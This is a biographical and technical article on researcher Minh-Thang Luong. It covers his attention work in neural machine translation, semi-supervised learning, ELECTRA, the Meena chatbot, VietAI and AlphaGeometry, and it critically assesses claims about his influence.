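# Minh-Thang Luong: from neural machine translation at Stanford to mathematical reasoning at Google DeepMind

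## From Singapore to Stanford: attention in machine translation

Minh-Thang Luong is a Vietnamese computer scientist who works on mathematical reasoning at Google DeepMind. According to his Google Research staff profile, *Thang Luong*, he is a Principal Scientist and Director of Research and has led the Superhuman Reasoning team since 2024. The ACL Anthology, the online archive of computational linguistics papers, lists him as *Minh-Thang Luong*, with Thang Luong as another name he publishes under. He became known for his doctoral work at Stanford on a way for a translation network to weigh the words of a sentence, usually called "Luong attention".

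Luong originally meant to do mathematics. At school he ranked eighth in Vietnam's selection for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, but the country took only six. "I was so sad. So, I quit math," he told the National University of Singapore (NUS) for an alumni profile. He returned to the subject through AI almost twenty years later. He studied computer science at NUS from 2005 to 2009 and worked there as a research assistant under his mentor, Min-Yen Kan. He started on search engines, then moved to machine translation because he was curious how anyone could translate into a language they did not know. One of the languages he worked on was Finnish, which he did not speak. He came to see this as an advantage, because it forced him to look for methods that would work for any language.

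Finnish also builds long words out of many parts, so text to be translated often contains word forms that never occurred in a system's training data. Luong's first papers, in 2010, dealt with such languages, and he continued to work on rare words through his doctorate. According to an early homepage at the Stanford NLP Group, he was in Kan's group until October 2010, then joined a speech-recognition group under Khe Chai Sim, and moved to Stanford in September 2011. Christopher Manning became his adviser there in 2012.

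Most translation systems at the time were phrase-based, meaning that they stored enormous tables of phrases with their translations and assembled sentences from these entries. Neural machine translation, in which a single network trained on pairs of sentences does the whole translation, developed while Luong was a student.

### How a network translates a sentence

A neural network computes with numbers, so a translation system first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers. It keeps a table with one vector for every word in its vocabulary. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network, so words with similar uses tend to end up with similar vectors. Luong's 2015 systems covered the 50,000 most frequent words of each language, with 1,000 numbers per word. They replaced every other word with a single symbol for "unknown".

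An encoder-decoder model joins two networks. The encoder reads the source sentence one word at a time and maintains a hidden state, a vector that it recomputes at each step from the new word and the previous state. Networks with this loop are called recurrent. Luong used a type called long short-term memory (LSTM), whose internal gates help it carry information across many steps. After the last word, the encoder's final state represents the whole sentence. The decoder starts from that state and produces the translation word by word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every word in the target vocabulary, based on the encoder's final state and the words it has already produced. Training adjusts both networks to make the human translations in the training data as probable as possible.

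The problem is the vector in the middle, which has the same length for a five-word sentence as for a fifty-word one. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) gives an example. One of its English test sentences described a doctor's right to admit patients, "based on his status as a health care worker". The plain encoder-decoder translated the beginning well but went wrong halfway through, and its French version based the right on "son état de santé", his state of health.

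Their remedy was attention, in which the model keeps the encoder's state for every source word and computes a new weighted average of those states for each word of the translation. They measured the effect in BLEU, a 0 to 100 score for how closely a machine translation matches human reference translations. From English to French, the plain model scored 17.82 and the model with attention scored 26.75 when both were trained on sentences of up to 50 words. Even an attention model trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50.

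### The 2015 attention paper

Attention was therefore about a year old when Luong took it up. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, simplified the mechanism and compared several versions of it. Suppose the decoder is about to produce a word. It has a current hidden state h, and the encoder has left one state s for each source word. A score function measures how well h matches each s, and the paper tries three such functions:

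- dot: h · s, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results;
- general: h · Ws, where W is a matrix that the network learns, so that any feature of one vector can count against any feature of the other;
- concat: v · tanh(W[h; s]), which joins the two vectors end to end and passes them through a small network with learned parameters W and v.

The softmax function then turns the scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The context vector c is the weighted average of the source states. The model combines c with h into an "attentional" state, tanh(W′[c; h]), where W′ is another learned matrix, and predicts the next word from that state.

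In a small example with dot-product scores, the decoder state is (1, 0) and three source words have the states (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The scores are 2, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and dividing each by their total of 11.11 gives weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The context vector is 0.67 × (2, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (1, 1), or about (1.58, 0.33). The first word gets the most weight because its state best matches the decoder's, but the other two still contribute.

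The mechanism described so far is global attention, which scores every source word at every step. This takes a lot of computation for long texts, so Luong and his co-authors also built local attention, which looks only at a window of source words around a position p, ten on either side in their experiments. The simpler variant assumes that the two languages follow roughly the same word order and sets p to the decoder's current position in the translation. The better variant predicts p from the decoder state and multiplies each weight by a bell curve centred on p. With their settings, a word five places from p keeps about 61% of its weight, and a word ten places away keeps about 14%.

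The paper also adds input feeding. In the basic scheme, the model makes each attention decision independently of the earlier ones, but a translator needs some record of which source words it has already covered. Input feeding therefore appends the attentional state from each step to the decoder's input at the next.

Luong and his colleagues acknowledged in the 2015 paper that global attention is close to Bahdanau and colleagues' method. The differences are simplifications. Bahdanau's model used only the concat score and computed attention before updating the decoder, comparing the source states with the decoder's previous state. Luong's model updated the decoder first and used its current state. It also took its states from the top layer of a stack of LSTMs, while Bahdanau's encoder read the sentence in both directions and joined the results.

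The main tests used English-to-German data from WMT, a yearly translation contest. On the 2014 test set the scores built up as follows.

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder without attention | 14.0 |
| With global attention | 16.8 |
| With global attention and input feeding | 18.1 |
| With local attention and input feeding | 19.0 |
| The same, with unknown words filled in afterwards | 20.9 |
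| Eight models combined, unknown words filled in | 23.0 |
| Best earlier neural system, also eight models | 21.6 |
| Phrase-based winner of the 2014 contest | 20.7 |

The paper's headline gain of 5.0 points is the rise from 14.0 to 19.0, of which input feeding contributed 1.3 points. Local attention's lead is smaller than it appears in the table, because the global rows use an early scoring function that ignored the source states. Global attention with the dot score reached 18.6, only 0.4 behind the best local model. On the 2015 test set, the combined system scored 25.9, against 24.9 for the contest's top entry. From German to English it scored 24.9, well below the 29.2 of a phrase-based system from Edinburgh.

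The comparison of score functions has held up less well. Concat did badly in the 2015 tests, though according to a footnote a shortcut in the implementation may have been the cause. In 2017 Luong, by then at Google, helped run a far larger comparison, *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (Britz, Goldie and colleagues), which used more than 250,000 hours of graphics-processor time on several hundred English-German runs. The additive score (the concat type) did slightly but consistently better than the multiplicative one (a relative of dot and general). With attention vectors of 512 numbers, the averages were 22.47 and 21.78. At about twice that size, the additive score averaged 22.10 and the multiplicative one fell to 18.22. Models with no attention reached 11.57 at best. On these figures, having attention matters far more than the choice of score, provided the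 vectors stay small. The reason to prefer the dot product is that it needs less computation.

Luong's habit of releasing his work probably helped it spread. The Stanford NLP Group put the code, prepared data and trained models online for anyone to use.

### Rare words, and what Luong expected next

The technique behind the table's 1.9-point gain from filling in unknown words dates from Luong's summer internship at Google in 2014, under Quoc Le. In *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Sutskever and colleagues (2014) first ran an alignment program over the training sentences to find which source word each target word translates. They then replaced each rare French word with a symbol that marked it as unknown and gave the relative position of its source word. The network learned to produce these symbols, and a final step looked up the source word in a dictionary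 or, if that failed, copied it unchanged. In one example, "ecotax" becomes "écotaxe" by lookup and the place name Pont-de-Buis is copied. Eight networks combined scored 37.5 BLEU from English to French, against 37.0 for the winner of the 2014 contest, and were the first neural system to beat a winning entry from that contest. The paper lists Luong, Ilya Sutskever and Le as equal contributors.

Copying a name fails when its spelling differs between languages, as with Christopher, which is Kryštof in Czech. For this reason, Luong and Manning (2016) dropped the dictionary in *Achieving Open Vocabulary Neural Machine Translation with Hybrid Word-Character Models*. Their network translates mostly word by word, with global attention and the general score. For a rare source word, a smaller LSTM builds a vector from the word's letters. When the network produces the unknown symbol, another LSTM spells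 out a word letter by letter. They trained all the parts together. Four such models combined scored 20.7 BLEU from English to Czech, up from the previous best of 18.8.

Current systems instead split text into subword units, frequent fragments that they can combine to form any word, as IEEE's overview *Neural machine translation* describes. But in *Salute the Classic*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2025) still count predicting rare words among the open difficulties for translation with large language models.

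Luong defended his thesis in May 2016, according to his later page at the Stanford NLP Group. That August he taught a tutorial with Kyunghyun Cho and Manning. Its abstract, *Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Cho and Manning, 2016), identified two promising approaches: training one network on several tasks at once, and using text that exists in only one language. The second is attractive because translated sentence pairs are scarce and single-language text is nearly limitless. Luong had already published on the multi-task approach with Sutskever and Le.

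### Did his attention upgrade Google Translate?

Luong's Google Research profile calls the attention mechanism from his 2015 paper "key to upgrading Google Translate in 2017", and NUS likewise credits his work with transforming the service that year. These claims can be checked against *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016), the technical account of the neural system behind the upgrade. That system had eight encoder layers and eight decoder layers. In side-by-side human ratings of translations of simple sentences, it made 60% fewer errors on average than Google's phrase-based system.

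Wu and colleagues used Bahdanau's type of attention. They call their attention module "similar to" his and describe its score function as a feed-forward network with one hidden layer, which is the additive score. They also feed the module the decoder's output from the previous step, an ordering that Luong had changed. They cite Luong's attention paper under "different kinds of attention mechanisms" in a list of techniques that others had proposed. Luong is not one of their paper's 31 authors.

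The dates do not support the claim either. The paper appeared in September 2016 and already describes "a production NMT system at Google". Luong started as an employee on 26 September 2016. In March 2017 Britz and colleagues wrote of production systems "now being deployed to end-users", so a rollout that continued into 2017 could explain the year in the profile. That rollout would not change which attention mechanism the documented system used. Google may have adopted the dot or general score in a later version, but the profile does not identify one.

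Luong's other work did influence Google's translation system. Wu and colleagues credit the rare-word paper with "perhaps the first successful attempt at surpassing phrase-based translation" and cite it as a model for their deep stack of LSTM layers. They rejected its way of handling rare words as unreliable at scale and used subword units instead. On the published evidence, calling his attention mechanism "key" to the system overstates its role.

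### From the dot score to the transformer

The architecture that replaced recurrent networks is a better measure of the attention paper's influence. In 2025 the Association for Computational Linguistics gave the paper its ten-year Test-of-Time Award, which recognises long-lasting impact on the field. It was the only winner from 2015 (ACL, 2025).

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Its attention compares a query with a set of keys to get weights, then uses those weights to average a set of values. In Luong's model, the decoder state serves as the query, and the source states serve as both keys and values. The transformer stacks the queries, keys and values into matrices Q, K and V and computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the number of entries in each key. As the paper states, this is dot-product attention except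 for the division by √d. In *20 Years of WMT*, a talk on the history of the contest, Koehn (2025) lists dot-product attention as a separate step in the "gradual evolution" towards the transformer, after recurrent models with attention and before the removal of the recurrent network.

The division flattens the weights. In the toy case, d is 2, so the scores 2, 0 and 1 shrink to about 1.41, 0 and 0.71, and the weights move from 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 to about 0.58, 0.14 and 0.28. The correction matters far more with vectors of several hundred numbers, because raw dot products can then grow so large that softmax puts nearly all the weight on one word and the network has trouble learning. *Attention Is All You Need* uses the dot product because it runs much faster on real hardware than the additive score, and adds the scaling because the unscaled dot product performs worse than the additive score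 when d is large. It cites the 2017 comparison that Luong co-wrote as evidence of that weakness.

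## The Google Brain years: unlabelled data, the Meena chatbot and VietAI

Luong joined Google in 2016 and worked in Google Brain, its deep-learning research group. His translation tutorial had covered learning from text that has no translation, and at Google Brain he extended this idea to images and to language in general.

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Labels are expensive because people have to supply them, for instance by naming the object in each photograph, while unlabelled photographs and text are almost free. Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small set of labelled examples and many unlabelled ones.

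One way to use the unlabelled examples is to have a trained model label them, producing what researchers call pseudo-labels. Because a model might learn nothing from its own guesses, several of Luong's papers make the task harder for the learner than for the labeller. One is Cross-View Training (2018), which he wrote with Kevin Clark, Christopher Manning and Quoc Le. According to the abstract on his ACL Anthology page, *Minh-Thang Luong*, a model makes a prediction from a whole unlabelled sentence, and auxiliary modules that receive only part of the sentence learn to match it. The modules share part of their network with the full model, so the full model improves as well. With 8 labelled examples per class, a later method, STraTA (2021), did about as well on one sentiment test as standard training with 67,000 labelled examples.

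### Noisy Student

In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019), Xie, Luong and colleagues applied the same principle to photographs. Researchers had long used ImageNet, a collection of images labelled in 1,000 categories, to compare image-recognition systems.

1. Train a teacher on the labelled ImageNet pictures. The first teacher was a network called EfficientNet-B7.
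2. Let the teacher label new images. The team took about 300 million from JFT, a Google collection, and ignored the labels they already had. A small network first discarded images that it could not place in any category with more than 30% confidence. The team then evened out the categories at 130,000 images each, which left 130 million images, 81 million of them distinct. Each pseudo-label was "soft", meaning that it spread probability over the categories and did not commit to one.
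3. Train a student on the labelled and pseudo-labelled images together, with noise. The student was EfficientNet-L2, a much larger network than the teacher.
4. Make the student the new teacher, relabel the images and train another student.

Without noise, a student that exactly copied its teacher would match every pseudo-label and learn nothing more from the unlabelled images. The team therefore distorted the student's images at random, switched off random units in its network (dropout) and skipped random layers (stochastic depth). The teacher labelled clean images with its whole network. Having to match those labels despite the noise pushed the student to rely on features that survive such changes. In a smaller experiment, a network that scored 84.0% from labels alone reached 85.1% as a noisy student, but only 84.3% when the team removed the noise from the unlabelled images.

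The large student reached 87.6% top-1 accuracy after the first round, 88.1% after the second and 88.4% after the third. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's first choice is correct. The previous record, 86.4%, had required 3.5 billion Instagram images with tags. EfficientNet-L2 scored 85.5% without the method, so the method added 2.9 points. It added only about 0.8 points to smaller networks when teacher and student were the same size and the team ran a single round. The 88.4% result therefore also depended on scale. The largest network took six days to train on 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips.

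The gain was larger on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because image-recognition systems misclassify them. The best score there rose from 61.0%, achieved by a different network, to 83.7%. The same network, EfficientNet-L2, scored 49.6% without the method. Xie and colleagues had not designed the method for robustness, but it improved accuracy on these photographs anyway. It gave little protection against deliberate attacks, however. Under one strong attack, which alters pixels to mislead the network, accuracy rose from 1.1% to 4.4%.

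Luong also worked on two related methods. Unsupervised Data Augmentation trains a model to give the same prediction for an unlabelled example and an altered copy of it, with no separate teacher. Patent Leaderboard's *Thang Minh Luong* page lists him as an inventor on Google's patent for the method, with Le, Qizhe Xie and Zihang Dai. Xie and colleagues found that methods of this kind did less well on ImageNet, because a model produces poor labels early in its training. Meta Pseudo Labels (2021) uses a teacher again, but keeps adjusting it based on how well the student does on labelled images. It reached 90.2% on ImageNet, according to the abstract on Luong's Google Research profile. Its first author was Hieu Pham, who had worked with Luong on the 2015 attention paper. Models that learn from images paired with captions have since passed both ImageNet results.

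### ELECTRA: learning from every word

Text can supply its own labels, because when a word is hidden, the original word is the right answer. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned this way. Its training procedure hid about 15% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in a passage and had the network restore them. The network processed the whole passage but was corrected only on those tokens.

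In *ELECTRA*, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) found a way to correct the model on every token. Suppose the word "boiled" is hidden in the sentence "She boiled the eggs for ten minutes". A small network, the generator, fills the gap, perhaps with "fried". The main model receives "She fried the eggs for ten minutes" and must decide whether each of the seven words is original or a replacement. If the generator happens to restore "boiled", that word counts as original. The generator learns to restore the hidden word, not to fool the main model, and its replacements become more plausible as it improves. After training, the researchers discard the generator and keep the main model.

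For a passage of 100 tokens, BERT gets about 15 corrections and ELECTRA gets 100. The generator needs extra computation, but it worked best at a quarter to a half of the main model's size. To find out where the benefit came from, Clark and colleagues compared the models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. BERT scored 82.2 and ELECTRA 85.0. When they counted ELECTRA's corrections only at the 15% of positions that the generator had filled, its score fell to 82.4, so nearly all of the advantage came from the other 85%.

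The savings were greatest for small models. ELECTRA-Small trained on one graphics processor in four days and scored 79.9 on GLUE. OpenAI's first GPT model scored 78.8 with about eight times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and roughly 30 times the computation. A large ELECTRA model performed about as well as RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, with less than a quarter of the computation. When trained with about as much computation as RoBERTa, it scored 89.4 on the GLUE test set, compared with RoBERTa's 88.1. The large-scale comparison is less exact because the two models were trained on different text and both test-set entries used extra techniques to raise their scores.

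ELECTRA could assess text but was not built to write it. GPT-style generative models have since replaced it for most purposes. Like ELECTRA, they learn from the whole passage, because they predict the next token at every position.

### Meena

Meena, which Google described in January 2020, is a generative chatbot. Other chatbots of the time often combined several components, such as hand-written rules and stores of ready-made replies. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) tested whether one large network could work without these components.

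Meena had 2.6 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for OpenAI's GPT-2, and used a variant of the transformer. The team collected public social-media conversations and treated each message as a reply to up to seven earlier ones. After filtering out spam, suspected bots and offensive messages, they had 867 million examples, or 40 billion words. Training took 30 days on 2,048 TPU cores.

Meena was trained only to lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the next token, or piece of text. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Meena's best version reached 10.2, with a vocabulary of 8,000 word fragments.

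The team devised the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) because perplexity does not directly measure the quality of a conversation. Human judges decide whether each reply makes sense in context and, if it does, whether it is specific to that context. In the paper's example, "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis" but would fit dozens of conversations, while a reply that mentions Roger Federer is specific. SSA is the average of the percentages of sensible and specific replies. People's replies made sense 97% of the time and were specific 75% of the time, for an SSA of 86%. The specificity question stops a chatbot from scoring well by being vague. A trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" was 70% sensible and 0% specific, so its SSA was 35%.

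In free conversations of 14 to 28 turns, the results were as follows.

| Speaker | SSA | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 86% | Google volunteers talking to each other |
| Meena, full version | 79% | With tuned sampling, a rule against repetition and a safety filter |
| Meena, base version | 72% | The network with simpler sampling |
| Mitsuku | 56% | Free web version, not the one that won chatbot contests |
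| Cleverbot | 56% | Through its public interface |
| DialoGPT | 48% | With Google's own code for choosing replies |
| XiaoIce | 31% | In Mandarin, with most volunteers sharing one account |

Meena's lead over the other chatbots is large, but the test conditions make some of the comparisons less reliable. XiaoIce's developers told the team that sharing an account harmed its performance, and they had designed it for long-term engagement, which SSA does not measure.

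The team was most interested to find that perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA across versions of Meena (R² = 0.93). Earlier research had found that automatic scores such as BLEU correlated poorly with human judgements of conversation. If perplexity did better, researchers could improve a chatbot by improving its predictions, without paying judges at every step. Adiwardana and colleagues suggested that human-level SSA might be achievable this way, though they did not know whether the trend would continue at lower perplexities.

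The paper's results show that Meena's SSA score depended on more than perplexity. The full version scored seven points higher than the base version with no change in the network's predictions. Better sampling added two points, and a rule that discarded replies repeating earlier turns added five. Such repetition had appeared in about a third of the base version's conversations. Both versions also drew 20 candidate replies and used the most probable one, which raised SSA by about ten points over a single draw, but drawing 400 made the replies less sensible.

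SSA is a weak test of factual accuracy. Judges were instructed to mark factual errors as not making sense, but small talk contains few facts to check, and the fixed set of test conversations had no arithmetic or harder factual questions. Meena's replies could also include made-up personal details. In one sample conversation, it replied that it lived in southern Arizona, which has no coast, and surfed there regularly. SSA does not measure safety either. A separate classifier removed potentially sensitive or toxic replies before the judges read them, so the 79% score is for the filtered system. The team acknowledged that SSA also does not measure empathy or deeper reasoning.

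### From Meena to LaMDA and Bard

According to his Google Research profile, Luong co-founded Project Meena. A March 2023 Wall Street Journal report, carried by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, does not mention him. According to that report, the chatbot began around 2018 as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, then an engineer at YouTube. De Freitas, listed as Adiwardana, is the first of eleven authors on the Meena paper, and Luong is the second. Luong's place in that list supports a major role, but the claim that he co-founded the project rests on his employer's profile.

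The Meena team wanted to release the chatbot, at least in a limited way, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project and a co-author of the paper, said that Google's leadership refused because Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. A Google spokesman said only that the chatbot had been through many reviews and that the company had held it back for various reasons over the years. Some employees also remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users provoked it into expressing support for Hitler. Nemade is the only named insider to have described the refusal, but his account is consistent with the paper, in which safety depended on a filter that SSA did not assess.

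Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, then joined the project. The team gave the model more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. Google showed recorded conversations with LaMDA in May 2021 but did not open it to the public. De Freitas and Shazeer left later that year to found the chatbot company Character. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that LaMDA was sentient, and Google rejected the claim. The company said it had put the system through 11 ethics reviews (Fortune, 2022).

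OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 led Google to announce its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Bard drew partly on the LaMDA work. In *Vietnamese researcher at Google recounts 'four magical days' on developing math Olympiad* (Lam, 2025), Luong said that Google had developed Bard in 100 days. Google renamed it Gemini in 2024.

According to Google's profile of him, Luong co-led Bard's multimodal development, the work that let it handle images and other media as well as text. Patent Leaderboard lists him as an inventor on two patents that Google received in 2024. One, with 15 co-inventors, covers managing multimedia content in language models, and the other covers generating multimodal responses. The patents support the claim that he worked in this area, but they do not show which of Bard's features were his.

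### VietAI and the New Turing Institute

Outside Google, Luong helped to build an AI teaching community in Vietnam. Hoang's presentation on VietAI, *Trends and developments in countries around the world* (2018), names Luong and Thuc Vu, head of the robotics company OhmniLabs, as the organisation's founders. VietAI began in 2017 as a hands-on training project and became a non-profit in 2018. That year it aimed to train 120 machine-learning engineers in four classes, covering basic machine learning and deep learning for images and language. It also planned monthly seminars with advisers in the United States.

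By September 2023 VietAI had become the New Turing Institute, with Vu Van, head of the English-learning app ELSA, as a third co-founder. That month, Fulbright University Vietnam and the institute announced in the university's *Artificial Intelligence Meets the Liberal Arts* (2023) that they intended to join forces. They planned to create Vietnam's first undergraduate major in AI and a research laboratory that would first study the safety of large language models. Luong's current Google profile describes the institute as a non-profit organisation and does not mention the university.

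The institute's size is hard to establish because the figures are self-reported and difficult to reconcile. According to the 2023 announcement, VietAI had a community of more than 24,000 members and had trained more than 1,000 engineers. New Turing Institute's *About NTI* page mentions a community of more than 4,000, while its page for corporate clients, *Future Proofing Workforce with AI for Team Training*, lists more than 4,000 trained professionals. These numbers may count different things, but the institute does not explain how it arrived at them.

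A lecturer's web page lists VietAI's advanced class on natural language processing for 2021, 2022 and 2023. In 2023, Luong and six co-authors, including the VietAI members Long Phan and Trieu Trinh, published a paper on medical text in Vietnamese, a language with little such data. They machine-translated 20 million English abstracts from PubMed into Vietnamese and trained a model, ViPubmedT5, on the result. According to the paper's abstract in the ACL Anthology, the model set new records on two Vietnamese tests, one for summarising medical text and one for working out what abbreviations mean. They also translated an English test of medical reasoning and had human experts correct the translation. The project combined Luong's work on translation with his work on scarce data, though general-purpose language models can now do much of this work.

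The institute now also runs the GStar Bootcamp, an intensive 12-week programme on large language models, research and leadership. According to the NUS alumni profile, it has drawn hundreds of applicants from more than 15 countries, including Singapore and the United States.

Luong says his own education motivates this work. "I want to nurture the talents, just like how my advisor mentored me," he told NUS. In the interview with Lam, he called young Vietnamese "unpolished gems", many of whom have a strong grounding in mathematics but lack long-term mentors. He recalled that he thought himself creative until he moved to Singapore, where he felt small, and that he felt even smaller in the United States. He also argued that Vietnamese schools need more flexible teaching because knowledge now goes out of date within months. He said students who rely too much on AI may lose the ability to think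 critically, but creative students can use it to find ideas they would not have had alone.

These are one man's impressions, and the institute has published no comparison of its students with similar students elsewhere. The best-known example of what he describes is Trinh, who later became lead author of the AlphaGeometry paper.

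## AlphaGeometry: proving olympiad geometry theorems

AlphaGeometry is a program that proves theorems in plane geometry. Trieu Trinh, Luong and three colleagues described it in Nature in January 2024. They tested it on problems from the IMO, the contest that Luong had narrowly missed as a schoolboy. Each country enters up to six students, who work on six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. The problems cover algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and each is worth 7 points, for a total of 42. The top half of the contestants receive medals. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that about 8% win gold.

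### Why geometry was hard to learn

A language model can learn to write proofs from examples, but geometry had very few examples that a computer could check. Proof checkers such as Lean accept only statements written in a formal language, and Lean lacked much of what was needed to state olympiad geometry problems. Specialised geometry languages could not express many human proofs, such as those that use complex numbers.

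Many problems also need an auxiliary construction, a point, line or circle that the proof requires but the problem does not mention. Deduction rules derive new facts about the points already in a figure, but they do not determine which of infinitely many possible points to add. Earlier programs relied on hand-written rules to make this choice.

Algebraic methods avoid the need for constructions. Wu's method, published in 1978, turns the premises and the conclusion into polynomial equations in the points' coordinates and checks whether the conclusion follows. In theory it can settle any problem of the kind AlphaGeometry handles, but it can run out of time or memory, and it produces no proof that a person could follow.

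### Inventing theorems to learn from

Noisy Student had stretched scarce labels with pseudo-labels. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, instead had a program invent theorems together with their proofs:

1. Draw random figures. The program generated nearly a billion sets of premises. It built each figure one object at a time, so that the premises could not contradict each other.
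2. Deduce everything possible. A symbolic engine, a program that applies exact logical rules, derived every fact it could reach from each figure.
3. Trace each fact back. For every derived fact, the program found the smallest set of premises and steps that it could identify as sufficient to prove it. The fact became a theorem, and the steps became its proof.
4. Separate the constructions. Some points in a proof play no part in stating the theorem. The program moved these points out of the premises and into the proof, where they became examples of auxiliary constructions.

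In the paper's example, the engine derives that HA is perpendicular to BC, where H is the intersection of the altitudes from B and C. The proof uses two more points, D and E, that aren't needed to state the result. A model trained on this example learns to add D and E when given only the statement.

The engine has two parts. One applies geometric rules of the form "if X, then Y". The other handles algebra by writing relations between angles, distances and the logarithms of ratios as linear equations. For example, a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d imply that a + c equals both 2b and 2d, so b = d. The engine alternates between the two parts, using the results of each in the other, until neither produces anything new.

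The team generated theorems and proofs for 72 hours on 100,000 processors and had 100 million of them after removing duplicates. About 9 million of the proofs contained auxiliary constructions. None of the olympiad test problems was among the theorems. The team then trained a transformer from scratch, first on all the proofs and then on the 9 million with constructions. The model had 151 million parameters, far fewer than Meena.

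### How it finds a proof

AlphaGeometry is a neuro-symbolic system, which combines a neural language model with an engine that applies exact rules. The engine first deduces everything it can from the problem. If it does not reach the goal, the language model proposes a construction to add to the figure, and the engine tries again.

The paper's simplest example is proving that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC with AB = AC. The engine cannot prove this from the given facts alone, so the model adds D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, because AB = AC, BD = DC, and they share AD. The two triangles are therefore congruent, so their angles at B and C are equal. Since D lies on BC, these are also the angles of the original triangle.

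Olympiad problems need more guesses, so AlphaGeometry keeps up to 512 promising sequences of constructions at once and extends them for up to 16 rounds. Its proof of Problem 3 from the 2015 IMO uses three auxiliary points. *AlphaGeometry* (Trinh and Luong, 2024) gives the length of that proof as 109 logical steps.

Trinh started the project. A New York Times report quoted in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* describes it as four years of his work and the subject of his doctorate at New York University. He pitched it to two Google researchers, who took him on as a resident from 2021 to 2023. The newspaper names Luong as principal investigator. The AlphaGeometry paper lists Trinh first and Luong last, with Yuhuai Wu, Quoc Le and Trinh's doctoral adviser, He He, between them.

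### The test on 30 problems

The team translated 30 IMO problems from 2000 to 2022 into AlphaGeometry's language. These were the 75% of eligible geometry problems that the language could express. The paper reports the following scores, including scores for versions of AlphaGeometry with parts removed.

| Method | Solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Wu's method, the previous best | 10 |
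| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written construction rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry without training on all proofs first | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without the extra training on constructions | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The engine solved 14 problems on its own, and the language model added 11 more. Training the model on the engine's ordinary deductions also helped, apparently because a construction is useful only if this particular engine can exploit it. With a fifth of the training data, the system still solved 21 problems.

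The average gold medallist would have solved 25.9 of the 30, the average silver medallist 22.9 and the average bronze medallist 19.3. These estimates count partial marks as fractions of a problem, so 4 points out of 7 count as 0.57. The comparison covers only one of the contest's four subjects, and the students worked from ordinary text. A coach of the US team recommended full marks for AlphaGeometry's solutions to both geometry problems from 2000 and both from 2015. That would have given it 14 points in each year, enough for a bronze medal.

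AlphaGeometry's true score may be 24. Trinh and Luong wrote that a computer had verified every solution, but Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, found a gap in the proof of Problem 1 from 2020. One step assumes that three points lie on a line without proving it. Duan and colleagues suspect a programming mistake.

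### How much does the language model contribute?

Three months after the Nature paper, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran Wu's method and solved 15 of the 30 problems, rather than the ten reported in Nature. Fourteen of these took less than five seconds each on a laptop. They could not translate four of the unsolved problems into their software. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine, without the language model, together solved 21. AlphaGeometry had failed to solve two of the problems that Wu's method solved, so the two systems combined solved 27, above the gold medallists' average.

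This showed that the original baseline was too weak. Wu's method doesn't use constructions, so the result did not show that classical methods could find them. The score of 21 also depended partly on newer work, since Trinh and colleagues had built the engine's algebraic part themselves.

The results of Duan and colleagues are a more direct challenge. Their solver, HAGeo, has no neural network and runs on ordinary processors. It calculates the coordinates of the figure and looks for points with suggestive properties, such as a place where three lines meet or a midpoint that happens to lie on a circle. It then adds a random selection of these points to the figure and runs its engine, making up to 4,096 attempts per problem. HAGeo solved 28 of the 30. Even a version that added purely random points solved 25, matching AlphaGeometry's reported score.

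Duan and colleagues also collected 409 olympiad problems, harder on average than the original 30. AlphaGeometry solved 177 of them, adding random points solved 204, and HAGeo solved 263. AlphaGeometry ran with a much narrower search than in the Nature paper, to fit the same machine and time limit. HAGeo's engine is also about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and, unlike AlphaGeometry's, can reason about two names for the same point. The comparison therefore does not isolate the value of the language model's suggestions.

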